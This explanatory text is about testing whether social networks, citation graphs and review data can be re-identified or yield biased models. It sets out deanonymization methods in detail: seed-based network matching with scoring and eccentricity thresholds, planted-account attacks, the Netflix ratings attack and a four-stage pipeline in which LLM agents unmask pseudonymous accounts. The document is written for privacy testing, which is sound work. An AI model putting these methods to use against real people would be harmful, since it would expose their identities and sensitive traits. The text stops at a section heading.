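# Privacy, re-identification and bias in machine learning on social, citation and review data

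## Social, citation and review data as networks, and the harms to check for

Social networks, citation databases and review sites record connections, such as who follows whom, which paper cites which, and how a customer rated a product. Data whose content lies partly in the links between records is called relational data. Companies and researchers train machine-learning models on it to suggest friends, rank papers and predict purchases, and they often share it with others after removing the names.

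Two kinds of harm can follow. In a harm by exposure, somebody learns a thing about a particular person that the data holder meant to keep back, such as a friendship or an illness. In a harm by skew, nobody learns anything about anyone, but a system trained on the data serves one group of people worse than another, for instance by rarely showing their papers. A dataset can be clean on one count and bad on the other, and the tests have little in common. To check for exposure, someone plays the attacker; to check for skew, someone compares results across groups. (In research on rankings, "exposure" on its own means the visibility that a ranking gives a person, paper or product. Harm by exposure has nothing to do with that.)

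### Three kinds of data, one structure

A follower network is the simplest case. Each person is a node, and each follow is an edge, a link between two nodes. If Ana and Ben follow each other and Carla follows Ben, then Ben's direct neighbourhood consists of Ben, everyone one edge away (Ana and Carla) and any edges among them. Ben's degree, the number of neighbours, is two. Following has a direction, since Ben need not follow Carla, but a friendship that both sides must confirm does not. D'Silva, Nepal and Kanhere (2026) warn in *SoK*, a survey of ways to release networks privately, that a method built for one kind of network may not work on the other.

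A citation graph (a "graph" is a network) contains several types of node and edge. Suppose Dana wrote paper P, Emil wrote paper Q, Q cites P, and Farah reviewed Q before publication. The people and papers are nodes, and "wrote", "cites" and "reviewed" are types of edge. Anyone can look up who wrote a paper and what it cites, but many journals keep reviewers' names secret. A single network can therefore hold both public edges and edges that nobody outside the editorial office should see.

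Review data usually come as a table:

| User | Kettle | Novel | Glucose meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 5 | 4 | – |
| u2 | 4 | – | 5 |
| u3 | – | 3 | 4 |
| u4 | 2 | 4 | – |

This table is also a network. Users are on one side and products on the other, and each filled cell is an edge with a score. No edge joins two users directly, but u1 and u4 are two steps apart because both rated the kettle.

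### What a link gives away

Some links are sensitive on their own. *De-anonymizing Social Networks* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2009) gives the example of a sexual-relationship network that records gender, where one edge can reveal a person's sexual orientation. A person's degree, which in this network is their number of recorded partners, is just as sensitive.

Most links don't identify anyone on their own, but a combination of them can. *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's privacy regulators, gives an example. A camera films a street on which many people wear black suits and many people walk dogs, but only one person does both. "The one in the suit with the dog" therefore picks out an individual without a name. For the EDPB, identifying people means telling them apart from others in some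 context, so that it becomes possible to treat them differently.

In a network, the pattern of connections around a person can identify them even after names are removed. *Privacy and Uniqueness of Neighborhoods in Social Networks* (2020) calls a node's neighbourhood unique if no other node's neighbourhood has the same shape without names. It also notes that a node with a unique degree, or number of connections, must have a unique neighbourhood. The reverse need not hold, because two people can each have thirty friends but differ in how those friends are connected to one another.

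In *The effect of distant connections on node anonymity in complex networks*, de Jong, van der Loo and Takes (2023) compared an attacker who knows the exact structure of a person's direct neighbourhood with one who also knows the friends of friends. With the extra knowledge, the share of unique nodes rose by 24 percentage points on average, and it more than doubled in 12 of 26 real networks. An attacker can also identify people who are not unique themselves, if they are known to be neighbours of a unique person and look different from that person's other neighbours. In many of the networks, one such extra link cut anonymity by more than half.

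Network data can also expose people who did not share it. When Ana uploads a contact list that includes Ben, she discloses their tie without Ben having a say. *IDP-Bench* (2026) uses the term interdependent privacy for situations in which one person's privacy depends on what others choose to share, and lists location records and genomes among the examples. *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (Schweitzer, 2014) estimated a lower bound on the effect for one trait, sexual orientation. Predictions of a user's orientation were more accurate when the user's network was larger and its members were more willing to share personal information. Users whose friends and friends of friends were numerous and alike were at higher risk. The paper showed that the information needed to compile hidden profiles this way is available, but offered no evidence that any site actually compiles them.

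### The vocabulary of re-identification

Re-identification means finding out whom a record without a name belongs to. The table above is pseudonymous because it replaces each name with a stable label, such as u2. Pseudonymity is weaker than anonymity. When adopting its guidance on pseudonymisation, the EDPB (2025) said that pseudonymised data remain personal data if someone could use additional information to tie them to a person. According to its 2026 draft, whether data are personal can depend on who holds them, because one holder may have the means to identify people and another may not.

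An attacker starts with auxiliary information, which is anything they already know from elsewhere and can use to match records. Suppose a colleague mentions giving the kettle four stars. Only u2 did that, so this harmless detail lets the attacker find out that the colleague also reviewed a glucose meter, and guess that someone in the household has diabetes.

If the colleague had mentioned only reviewing the kettle, u1, u2 and u4 would all remain possible matches. The people behind those three rows form the anonymity set, the people to whom a given record could still belong. Hansen, in a draft lexicon of privacy terms for Internet standards, describes it as a set of people whom the observer cannot tell apart. If the colleague had also mentioned the novel, the set would shrink to two.

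*k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) defines a release of records about people as k-anonymous if each person's information cannot be distinguished from that of at least k − 1 others in the release. If an attacker knows only which products people rated, u1 and u4 meet this condition for k = 2. If the attacker also knows the scores, they do not, because one gave the kettle five stars and the other gave it two. Rows u2 and u3 fail in both cases, so the table as a whole is not 2-anonymous. Researchers apply the same condition to networks by requiring each node to share a feature, such as its degree or the shape of its direct neighbourhood, with at least k − 1 others. A claim of k-anonymity therefore means little without a statement of which features the attacker knows.

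Data that satisfies k-anonymity can still reveal private information. Both u1 and u4 gave the novel four stars, so an attacker who cannot tell which of them is the target still learns the target's score. The handbook entry *L2.k anonymity* gives a more serious example, in which any of three patients could be Bob and all three have had a stroke. This was Narayanan and Shmatikov's basic objection to k-anonymity. They also objected that the schemes of the time assumed an attacker who knows only a person's immediate surroundings in the network, when a more likely attacker has a whole second network with some of the same members.

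Precision and recall measure how well a re-identification attempt went. Suppose an attacker holds a named network that includes 200 of the 1,000 people in an unnamed network. The attacker puts names to 50 of the unnamed records and gets 40 right. Precision is the share of guesses that are right, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Recall is the share of the people in both networks whom the attacker correctly names, here 40 out of 200, or 20%. If the attacker instead named 200 records and got 80 right, recall would double to 40% and precision would halve to 40%.

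Counting only findable people matters because adding 1,000 empty accounts to the network would halve the share of all accounts that the attacker re-identifies, though the attack would be exactly as good as before. Narayanan and Shmatikov raise this problem and count only people present in both networks, giving more weight to those with more links. Their "error rate" divides wrong matches by findable people, not by guesses. Ignoring the weights, the first attacker's ten mistakes would give an error rate of 5% if they all concerned findable people, even though a fifth of the guesses were wrong.

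The EDPB says an identification technique can succeed even if it works against only one person in a large dataset, so low recall does not rule out identification. But the attacker must know which guess to trust. In one of the board's examples, someone infers salaries across a large organisation and reliably gets one right, but can only guess which one. The board does not count this as identification.

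### How links carry an imbalance between groups

People tend to link to people like themselves, a tendency called homophily. The easiest measure of it is the share of edges that join two members of the same group, but this is misleading because it depends on group sizes. In a network where one group makes up 90% and the other 10%, links formed with no regard to group would fall inside a group 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). With two equal groups, the same 82% would mean strong homophily, because chance would give 50%. Saxena, Kumar and Meena (2025), in *Homophily in Complex Networks*, review sixteen measures for ordinary networks and criticize several of them for this dependence on group size. Others, such as Coleman's index, compare the observed links with what chance would produce.

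Homophily skews the output of systems that learn from links. Suppose a site suggests accounts followed by the accounts a user already follows, and 10% of its members belong to a minority. Majority members direct 5% of their follows to the minority, and minority members direct half of theirs to it. A random suggestion to a majority member then has about a 7% chance of being a minority account (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.5), below the minority's 10% share of members, even though the rule doesn't use group membership. Each suggestion a user accepts adds a link that shapes later suggestions. Saxena and colleagues list reinforced segregation, narrower access to information and favour towards majorities among the effects that strong within-group ties can have on algorithms.

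Many current systems use a graph neural network, a model that makes predictions about a node from its own features and those of its neighbours. A feature is any number attached to the node, such as posts per week. In each of its layers, the model summarises the current numbers of a node's neighbours, often by averaging them, and mixes the summary with the node's own numbers using weights learned in training. For example, if a user posts four times a week and has neighbours who post once, twice and three times, the neighbours average two, and an equal mix gives the user a new value of three. In the next layer, the neighbours' values already include information from their own neighbours, so after two layers a node's value also reflects people two edges away. Researchers call this message passing.

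Averaging over neighbours brings out what they have in common, including their group. Suppose that members of group A post ten times a week on average and members of group B six, with a standard deviation of four in each. One person's count is then a poor clue to their group. If we average the counts of ten neighbours who all belong to that person's group, the gap between the groups is still four, but the standard deviation shrinks to about 1.3, so the average predicts the group fairly reliably. Deleting the column for gender or ethnicity therefore does little good. *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes how repeated layers can encode group membership in a model's internal numbers even when the trait is missing from the input. *FairProp* (2026) cites studies in which message passing amplified such bias and led to unequal results for different groups, in both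 node classification and link prediction. The effect needs homophily; if people chose their neighbours without regard to group, the gap between the two averages would vanish.

### Questions to settle before a test

An inventory of columns is not enough to describe relational data, because a node's degree and neighbourhood are also information, and no column lists them. It helps to record which edges are public, as with citations, and which are secret, as with reviews, and whether edges have dates or scores. D'Silva and colleagues warn that attributes and timestamps raise the privacy risk compared with a plain, static network.

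Narayanan and Shmatikov describe attackers with different targets. A government agency may want to identify everybody, a marketer many people, and a stalker or nosy colleague one person. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) asks data holders to imagine a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person who uses the internet, libraries and public records and makes enquiries. The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, which is under review after a change in the law, now lists AI chatbots among such a person's sources. The EDPB advises against ruling out attackers just because they seem to have no motive, since motives change and identification can happen by accident. It also expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of an attack, so data holders may need to reconsider attackers they ruled out a few years ago as too poor or too unskilled.

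The measured risk of re-identification depends heavily on what the attacker is assumed to know. *Fuzzy k-anonymity in complex networks* (de Jong, van der Loo and Takes, 2026) measured how many nodes were unique by degree and by the number of triangles around them, meaning pairs of neighbours who are themselves neighbours. When the attacker's figures could be off by up to 5%, which is realistic for a friendship network that changes daily, an average of 64% of the previously unique nodes across 39 real networks had at least one lookalike. Assuming exact knowledge can thus badly overstate the risk. But this reduction applies to an attacker who knows only the direct neighbourhood, and the same three researchers had already shown how much knowledge of the next step out adds to the risk. It is safer to test with both exact and approximate knowledge, and to report both results.

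Small groups in a homophilous network are the obvious ones to check for harm from skewed results, and a tester needs to know their share of the population for comparison. Privacy exposure is also uneven. In Schweitzer's study, users with many similar friends were easier to predict, and de Jong and colleagues found in 2023 that networks with more links per person tended to have more unique nodes. An average over everyone can hide both the skew and the uneven exposure.

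The last thing to check is the form of the release, which may be the data, a trained model or only statistics. Record-level data with many details per person are the easiest to attack, and the ICO points out that a publisher can almost never retract what it has made public. If the holder controls who gets access, it may be able to share more detail. Statistics are safer, but combining two of them can reveal facts about one person. In an EDPB example, a company reports that its six engineers earn €550,000 in total, and an internal report puts the cost of a team of five of them at €480,000, so anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. Similarly, subtracting a forum's edge count on the day after one member left from its count on the day before would reveal that member's degree. Differential privacy is designed to limit what such subtraction reveals, by guaranteeing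 that a result would be almost equally likely with or without any one record. For a model, it matters who can query it, because a person with access can enter what they know about somebody and see what the model returns.

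## Testing whether a network without names can be re-identified

The simplest test uses only the network itself. The tester picks a feature that an attacker might know about a person, such as their degree, and counts the people whose value nobody else in the network shares. An attacker who knows such a person's exact value, and knows that the person is in the network, can find their record with certainty. Researchers call the share of people with a unique value the network's uniqueness.

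### Counting people without a lookalike

The share of people who can be singled out depends heavily on the feature used. *A systematic comparison of measures for publishing k-anonymous social network data* (de Jong, van der Loo and Takes, 2024) compares six features on real networks of up to 1.6 million links. Degree was the weakest, singling out only a tiny share of people in every network. Adding the number of links among a person's neighbours raised uniqueness sharply in many networks, sometimes almost to the level given by a complete map of the direct neighbourhood.

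A list of the neighbours' degrees often made more people unique than the complete map of their direct neighbourhood. If Ana's three friends have 7, 12 and 40 friends, few other people will have the same list, and most of those 59 links lead to people outside her direct neighbourhood. The list was also among the quickest features to compute, so it is a better first test than degree and takes little extra work. Even when an attacker started with degrees alone, using the few unique people to identify their neighbours made far more people unique.

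A tester can roughly estimate the risk before counting anything. According to *Privacy and Uniqueness of Neighborhoods in Social Networks*, it depends largely on the network's average degree. Outside a narrow band of values, either almost everyone or almost nobody is identifiable from their direct neighbourhood, and the risk is high once the average exceeds 10. In the artificial networks that de Jong and colleagues generated for their 2023 study, an attacker who also knew the friends of friends could single out almost everyone once the average passed about five. Adding people at the same average degree protected members against an attacker who knew only the direct neighbourhood, but hardly helped against one who also knew the friends of friends.

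All these counts assume exact knowledge. Fuzzy k-anonymity, which de Jong and colleagues applied to degrees and triangle counts in 2026, instead allows a percentage tolerance, φ. Someone is a person's lookalike if both of their numbers are within φ of that person's. With a tolerance of 20%, the lookalikes of someone with ten friends and ten triangles are all those with eight to twelve of each. The relation does not always hold in reverse, because ten is 25% more than eight, so the person with ten friends is not a lookalike for someone with eight.

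The average share of unique nodes that gained a lookalike rose from 22% at a tolerance of 1% to 64% at 5% and 82% at 10%. Because the tolerance is a percentage, it allows little error for people with few links. Missing one friend in twelve is an error of 8%, so at 5% the attacker must still know the exact degree of anyone with fewer than twenty friends. Some small networks full of such people gained anonymity only at 10%. If an attacker could easily miss a friend, the 5% count still overstates the risk to people with few links. But a single lookalike is enough to make a person count as anonymous, and that leaves the attacker an even chance of guessing right. Counting the people with fewer than, say, five lookalikes would also be useful.

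Most releases contain more than links. Horawalavithana, Gandy and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity, Topology, and the Risk of Node Re-identification in Labeled Social Graphs*, used machine-learning attacks to study how a yes-or-no attribute on each node affects anonymity. Diversity in that attribute across the population consistently reduced anonymity, so a count based on links alone can understate the risk.

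Whole-population networks are the hardest to judge. Statistics Netherlands has built one from official registers, with family, household, work, school and next-door-neighbour ties. *Fragmentation of a longitudinal population-scale social network* (2026) uses yearly versions from 2010 to 2021. The version in *Socio-economic Segregation in a Population-Scale Social Network* (2023) has 17.2 million people and 1.3 billion links, or at least 75 links per person. That is far above the rule-of-thumb limit of 10, but many links come in blocks. Pupils in one class, for example, will have much the same classmates.

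No uniqueness count for such a network appears to have been published. In the congress abstract *Anonymity and Disclosure Control for Network Data*, de Jong, van der Loo and Takes (2025) warn that limited knowledge of the links around a person may be enough to re-identify them in a population-scale network, but they give no figures. The largest network in their fuzzy study has 3.2 million nodes and fewer than six links per node, so the study provides little evidence about a denser network five times that size.

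### Matching against a second network

A uniqueness count models an attacker who looks up one person at a time. In 2009, Narayanan and Shmatikov published an attack designed to name as many people as possible at once. The attacker has the unnamed network and a named one with some of the same members, and matches members across the two using only their links. A data holder who can get a suitable named network can run the same procedure as a test.

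The attacker needs a few seeds, people whose records they can already locate in both networks. The attacker may know their own record and those of their friends, pay a few members for information, or take a contact log from a stolen phone. Narayanan and Shmatikov also describe a way to search for seeds. The attacker takes four people who are all linked to one another, notes each one's degree and how many neighbours each pair shares, and looks in the unnamed network for a group of four that matches within a margin of error. The search fails if more than one group matches. Narayanan and Shmatikov found this feasible on a network of 5.3 million users of the blogging site LiveJournal.

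From the seeds, the attacker works outwards. Suppose Gita is in the named network and the attacker has not matched her yet, but has matched several of her friends. For every unmatched node in the unnamed network, the attacker counts how many of its neighbours are matches of Gita's friends, and divides by the square root of the node's degree. Take three candidates, in a network where links have no direction:

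| Candidate | Neighbours matched to Gita's friends | Degree | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 9 | 3 ÷ √9 = 1.0 |
| Y | 4 | 100 | 4 ÷ √100 = 0.4 |
| Z | 1 | 4 | 1 ÷ √4 = 0.5 |

Y has the higher raw count, but it has a hundred neighbours and would probably share a few with almost anyone. A third of X's neighbours are matches of Gita's friends, so X has the higher score. Narayanan and Shmatikov modelled the division on cosine similarity, a standard measure that divides the overlap between two sets by the square root of the product of their sizes. They left out the size of Gita's own circle, which is the same for every candidate and so doesn't affect the ranking. In a network with directed links, such as follows, the attacker computes one score from incoming links and one from outgoing links and adds them.

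The eccentricity test then checks whether the best-scoring candidate stands out. The attacker subtracts the second-best score from the best and divides by the standard deviation of all the scores. Here that is (1.0 − 0.5) ÷ 0.26, or about 1.9. If the result is below the attacker's chosen threshold, the attacker accepts no match. A higher threshold gives fewer but more reliable matches.

The eccentricity is 1.9 only if X, Y and Z are the only candidates. In a real attack, every unmatched node is a candidate, and most score zero. Adding 997 zeros to the three scores above shrinks the standard deviation to about 0.04 and raises the eccentricity to about 13. A threshold that worked on one network may therefore be far too lax or too strict on another.

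The last check is the reverse match, in which the attacker starts from X and looks for its best match in the named network. Suppose Gita has 25 friends there and Hugo, who is also unmatched, has nine. Both are friends with the three people whose matches are X's neighbours, so Gita scores 3 ÷ √25 = 0.6 and Hugo scores 3 ÷ √9 = 1.0. X fits Hugo better, so the attacker drops the match between Gita and X. If Gita had scored highest, the attacker would have kept the match and used it as evidence about her other friends. Early matches rest on little evidence, so the attacker revisits them and changes them if newer matches support a different pairing.

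### What the Flickr and Twitter experiment found

Narayanan and Shmatikov tried this on real data they collected in late 2007 and early 2008. The named network was Flickr, a photo-sharing site, with 3.3 million users, and the unnamed one was Twitter, with 224,000 users in their sample. To know which matches were right, they looked for people with the same username or name on both sites and discarded pairs that could easily be coincidences, which left about 27,000 known pairs. They drew 150 seeds at random from the pairs whose Flickr account had at least 80 links.

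The attack matched 30.8% of the known pairs correctly and 12.1% wrongly, and left 57% unmatched. These percentages are weighted by number of links, so they are not shares of the 27,000 people. Recall was about 31%, and precision was about 72% (30.8 ÷ 42.9), counting only guesses about people in the known pairs. About 28% of those guesses were therefore wrong. The paper's headline error rate of 12% is lower because it also counts the unmatched pairs in the denominator.

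Many of the wrong matches were near misses. Of all the wrong matches, 41% landed on a node directly linked to the right one, and about 55% landed on someone who reported the same US state or non-US country. Only 27% were wrong on both counts. A patient attacker could correct some near misses by hand, and even an uncorrected one can reveal roughly where someone lives.

The known pairs may have made the attack look more successful than it would be on other users. Narayanan and Shmatikov acknowledge that people who use the same distinctive username on two sites could be unusually early and active users. People who use different names may also be harder to match. On the other hand, fewer than 15% of these people's relationships appeared on both sites, which made the attack more difficult. The strongest part of the result is that the attack worked at all with so little overlap.

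### Seeds and noise

The attack's success changes abruptly with the number of seeds. Narayanan and Shmatikov extracted pairs of networks from one real social network. Each network had more than 100,000 people, about 40% of whom were also in the other network of the pair. With too few seeds, the attack stopped after correctly naming a few dozen people at most. With enough seeds, it spread through the network and named a roughly constant share of people, even when more seeds were added. Almost all of the change happened between 15 and 45 seeds.

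The eccentricity test may explain why the attack spreads only once the attacker has enough seeds. When only a handful of people have matches, hardly anyone has more than one matched friend, so many candidates tie and the test rejects them all. Once a few people have several matched friends, each new match adds evidence for others, leading to more matches. Narayanan and Shmatikov warn against reading much into the exact numbers, which depend on the network and on how the attacker chooses seeds. In practice, an attacker can collect seeds a few at a time until the attack spreads.

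Noise in the links has a gentler effect. The researchers simulated it by making two copies of a network and deleting links at random from each. Deleting a third from each copy leaves four ninths of the links in both copies and eight ninths in at least one, an overlap of 50%. The attack identified fewer people when there was less overlap, but with 50 seeds it still succeeded on a large scale. The right candidate only has to keep more matched neighbours, relative to its degree, than any rival. Random deletions weaken the evidence for the right candidate without strengthening a rival, so people with many links usually remain identifiable, while people with few links may lose what little evidence there was. A defence that alters links at random should therefore be tested against this attack at several levels of noise before anyone relies on it.

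### Accounts planted before the release

An attacker who knows that a network will be released can add accounts to it beforehand. Backstrom, Dwork and Kleinberg described this active attack in 2007. The attacker creates a small group of accounts, links them to one another in a distinctive pattern, and links each target to a different combination of them. One target might be linked to planted accounts 1 and 3, and another to 2 and 3. After the release, the attacker finds the planted accounts by searching for the pattern and identifies the targets by their links to those accounts. The attacker can then see, for example, whether two targets are linked.

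Narayanan and Shmatikov doubted that the active attack would work on a large scale. Planting thousands of nodes in a telephone network would be too expensive, and many sites show a link only after both sides confirm it. Planted accounts may also be conspicuous, because real users have little reason to follow them back. In the LiveJournal network, they looked for groups of seven nodes with a chain of links running through all of them and no incoming links from outside. They found none, so a planted group of that kind would have stood out. They considered the active attack more useful for obtaining the few seeds that the matching attack needs.

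In contrast, Estrada-Moreno, Fernández and colleagues (2025) write in *On the (k, ℓ)-multiset anonymity measure for social graphs* that defenders cannot reliably spot planted accounts. The LiveJournal check does not refute this, since it works only if nobody follows those accounts back. An account that behaves like an ordinary user will probably attract a few followers, so a data holder should not count on catching planted accounts.

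Trujillo-Rasua and Yero proposed (k,ℓ)-anonymity to measure resistance to this attack, where ℓ is the largest number of accounts the attacker controls. For any choice of up to ℓ attacker accounts, every other account must have the same distances to those accounts as at least k − 1 others. Distance is the number of links on the shortest path between two accounts.

A small example is a ring of five people, each linked to the next. If person 1 is the attacker, persons 2 and 5 are one step away and persons 3 and 4 are two steps away. Each of these four people is at the same distance as one other, so the ring meets the condition for k = 2 and ℓ = 1. If persons 1 and 2 are both attackers, person 3 is at distances 2 and 1 from them, person 4 at 2 and 2, and person 5 at 1 and 2. No two people have the same pair of distances, so k falls to 1.

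Estrada-Moreno and colleagues think this assumes too strong an attacker, because changes to the network before release can make it impossible to tell the planted accounts apart. Their variant uses only the collection of distances, ignoring their order. Persons 3 and 5 then look the same, since each is one step from one planted account and two steps from the other, but person 4 is still unique.

Under either version, nearly every real social network would get the worst possible score, k = 1, because it has at least one member with only one link. An attacker in that member's position can single out the person at the other end, who is the only one at distance 1. This takes only one attacker, however large the network is. The measure is also slow to compute. The underlying problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently for all large networks, and Estrada-Moreno and colleagues tested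 their program on networks of up to 100 nodes.

Testing whether an attacker could find the planted accounts again is often more informative. A tester can add a group of them to a copy of the data, make the changes the holder plans to make before release, and search for the group. If repeated searches for different groups fail, the attacker loses their starting point, and the distances hardly matter.

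### Recognising people by how they communicate

An attacker needs neither seeds nor an overlapping period if the data also record when people were in contact. Creţu, Monti and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time*, studied 43,606 subscribers of a mobile phone company over 35 weeks. The records showed who called or texted whom, when and for how long, but contained no names or content. The first 15 weeks served as the unnamed dataset. The attacker tried to find a target in it using one later week of data about that person.

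The attacker saw the target's two-step interaction graph, which contains the calls and texts of the target and the target's contacts. Each person's graph had its own pseudonyms, so the attacker could not match pseudonyms across graphs. The researchers summarised each person's behaviour in numbers, such as how many contacts they had, and used a graph neural network to turn each weekly graph into a profile. They trained it until two profiles of the same person from different weeks were closer together than profiles of different people. The attacker then picked the person in the dataset whose profile was closest to the target's.

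Matching on a two-step graph, which covers the calls and texts of the target's contacts as well as the target's own, identified the right person among more than 43,000 candidates 52.4% of the time when the target's data came from the week after the dataset ended. The right person was among the ten closest profiles 77.2% of the time. The success rate was 14.7% with only the target's own calls and texts, and 56.7% with a three-step graph. Much of the identifying information therefore lay in how the target's contacts behaved, which the target cannot control.

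The success rate fell by about one and a half percentage points a week, and after 20 weeks the attack still identified 24.3% of people from the two-step graph. It did worse in weeks with a national holiday, as one would expect if it relies on people's routines. Using 16 weeks of data about the target instead of one week raised the rate to 66.0%. People with more interactions, spread evenly over their contacts, tended to be easier to identify.

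The experiment made the attacker's task easier because every target was in the dataset and the attack always named somebody. An attacker who did not know whether a person was in the data would need a way to decline a match, and would make mistakes about people who were absent. But the method did about as well on people it had not seen in training as on those it had. It also identified 26.4% of 587 students using only their direct contacts in Bluetooth records of which phones had been near one another.

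Creţu and colleagues showed that an attacker can use behaviour alone to link many people's records from month to month, even when a company takes the common precaution of giving everyone new pseudonyms each month. They argued that such records would probably not count as anonymous under EU law.

### What a low match rate shows

A high match rate is a good reason to stop a release, but a low one is harder to interpret. Creţu and colleagues reran a matching method from 2014 on their telephone data, and it identified 0.3% of people, while their own method identified 52.4%. A tester who had only the older method would have concluded that the data were safe. Using too few seeds can mislead in the same way, since a test with ten seeds might identify almost nobody when one with fifty would identify thousands.

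The choice of named network matters just as much. Among users who gave names, only 24% of the names on Twitter also occurred on Flickr, and 5% of the names on Flickr occurred on Twitter. By comparison, 64% of Facebook users at the time were also on MySpace, so an attacker with that pair would have had many more shared users to match. Testers usually take whichever second network is available, so a low match rate shows only that an attacker with that network, those seeds and that method would fail. A better-equipped attacker might re-identify many more users.

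A tester can learn more by making the second network. Following Narayanan and Shmatikov, they can split their own data into two overlapping parts, delete some links from each, and repeat the attack with different amounts of overlap and different numbers of seeds. This shows under which conditions the attack spreads well beyond the seeds, and the data holder can then ask who might meet them. For example, a former partner company with last year's copy of the network might have nearly all the people and most of the links.

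Even if an attack finds few matches, the tester should check whether those with the highest eccentricity are mostly right, because an attacker would then know which guesses to trust. The tester should also count how often the right person is on a shortlist of ten, since an attacker who knows somebody's job or home town may be able to pick them out from that list. The result may also become outdated, because Narayanan and Shmatikov expected the overlap between social networks to grow as the networks did.

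## Testing whether ratings, reviews and posts identify their authors

Reviewers may have no social links on a site for an attacker to match, but their ratings can still identify them. In the classic demonstration, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) used the ratings of 500,000 subscribers that Netflix, then a film-rental company, had published without names for a public contest to improve its recommendations. Their paper, *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that an attacker who knows only a little about a subscriber can easily find that person's record. Using the Internet Movie Database (IMDb) as background information, they found the Netflix records of known users, which revealed the users' apparent political preferences and other potentially sensitive details.

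### Why a few obscure films are enough

Suppose that 200,000 of the 500,000 subscribers rated a blockbuster and only 100 rated a documentary. If people chose films independently, about 32,000 subscribers would have rated three such blockbusters (500,000 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), so an attacker who knows that someone rated all three has learned little. On average, only 0.02 subscribers would have rated two such documentaries (100 × 100 ÷ 500,000), so someone who rated both is almost certainly the only one who did. People don't really choose independently, since fans of one documentary about bees will seek out the next. But the overlap would have to be 50 times larger than chance before there was, on average, one other subscriber who had rated both.

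The attack exploits this by giving each film a weight of 1 divided by the logarithm of the number of people who rated it. With base-10 logarithms, the documentary gets 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 and the blockbuster 1 ÷ 5.3 = 0.19. A record that shares two such documentaries with the target scores 1.0, while one that shares four blockbusters scores only 0.75. The network attack similarly discounted evidence that many people could produce, by dividing by the square root of a candidate's degree.

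The 2008 attack counted a shared film only if the scores were similar and the dates were close. If the attacker misremembered a date, the right record lost that film's weight but was not ruled out, so the attack tolerated mistakes in what the attacker knew. As in the network attack, the attacker made no guess if the best match fell below a chosen threshold.

The attack needed no seeds and no links between people, but it did need some of the target's ratings from another source. Both sources had to have the same regular structure, with titles, scores and dates. Most of what people write online lacks this structure. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that this lack of structure kept pseudonymous accounts on forums and review sites largely safe for so long. A skilled investigator could work out who someone was by reading their posts,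 but few targets justified the hours of work.

### Inferring traits from posts

Staab and colleagues showed in 2024 that large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, can infer a writer's traits, such as location, occupation and income, from text with high accuracy. Lermen and colleagues report that AutoProfiler, a system of four cooperating LLM agents later built by Du and colleagues, extracted sensitive traits from pseudonymous accounts with 85% to 92% accuracy. Writers can reveal traits without stating them outright. For example, someone who complains about delays on one tram line and about marking exam papers reveals their city and job.

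Such traits can harm someone whose name stays unknown, for instance if a site charges more to accounts whose posts suggest an illness. Several traits together can also identify someone, as several films can. Suppose a site has a million users, of whom 1 in 200 lives in Leeds, 1 in 300 teaches chemistry and 1 in 500 keeps bees. If the traits are independent, the expected number of users with all three is about 0.03 (1,000,000 ÷ 30,000,000). Sweeney, who defined k-anonymity, found that ZIP code, birth date and gender alone could single out 87% of the US population.

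### An attack in four stages

Lermen and colleagues kept the outline of the Netflix attack and used LLMs at each step. Their attacker has one person's profile and a large pool of candidate profiles, and must either name a match or decline to guess.

- **Extract.** An LLM reads everything an account has posted and condenses it into a short profile, such as "chemistry teacher, Leeds, keeps bees". In the Netflix attack the data arrived ready-made at this point.
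- **Search.** Another model converts each profile into an embedding, a long list of numbers, in such a way that profiles with similar meanings get similar lists. A computer can then pull the nearest profiles out of thousands or millions.
- **Reason.** An LLM reads the shortlist of 15 to 100 candidates and picks the most likely one. In two of the three main tests, a stronger model then compared that candidate with the target in more detail.
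- **Calibrate.** The attacker ranks the proposed matches by confidence and discards those below a cut-off.

The Reason stage differs most from the older method, which could only return the record with the highest similarity score. The older attack would miss a true match that ranked eighth, but an LLM that reads all the candidates may notice that only the eighth mentions the right school.

Testers need to know the right answers to score such an attack, and they don't have them for genuinely pseudonymous accounts. Lermen and colleagues therefore took accounts whose owners had publicly linked them to a real identity, and removed the link and other direct identifiers. In other tests, they split one person's posts into two halves and tested whether the attack could match them.

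### Finding Hacker News accounts from LinkedIn profiles

In the first of these tests, the attacker knows a person's name and career and tries to find that person's pseudonymous account. Lermen and colleagues collected 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They used an LLM to strip names, web addresses and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News data, then searched for each person among about 89,000 accounts.

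| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 98% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and Search only | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| With Reason, low effort | 55.0% | 44.8% | 36.0% |
| With Reason, high effort | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

Increasing the stronger model's "effort", or how long it reasons before it answers, made a clear difference only at the strictest cut-off. The Reason stage as a whole had a much larger effect, raising recall at 99% precision from 4.4% to 45.1%.

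The gap between 0.1% and 45.1% is partly due to the older method being poorly suited to the task. Narayanan and Shmatikov designed their attack for ratings, but here it used a checklist of 332 attributes such as programming languages, employers and cities. It ranked the right account first for only 5.1% of people. The Reddit tests described below are a fairer comparison.

The 45.1% recall at 99% precision is also uncertain. It rests on about 445 right guesses and four or five wrong ones, so one or two more errors could shift the 99% cut-off substantially. In their analysis of pool size, Lermen and colleagues report a recall of 33.0% for the same pool and precision, and they do not reconcile the two numbers. At 90% precision, where there are dozens of errors, the two analyses agree to within a percentage point. It is safer to treat recall at 99% precision as roughly between a third and a half.

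A larger pool of candidates protected people only a little. At 90% precision, recall was 68.3% with 1,000 candidates and 55.2% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues fitted a line to these results, on which recall fell by about nine percentage points for every tenfold increase in the pool. The line gives a recall of 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million, but they did not test pools of that size.

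### Rejoining split Reddit accounts

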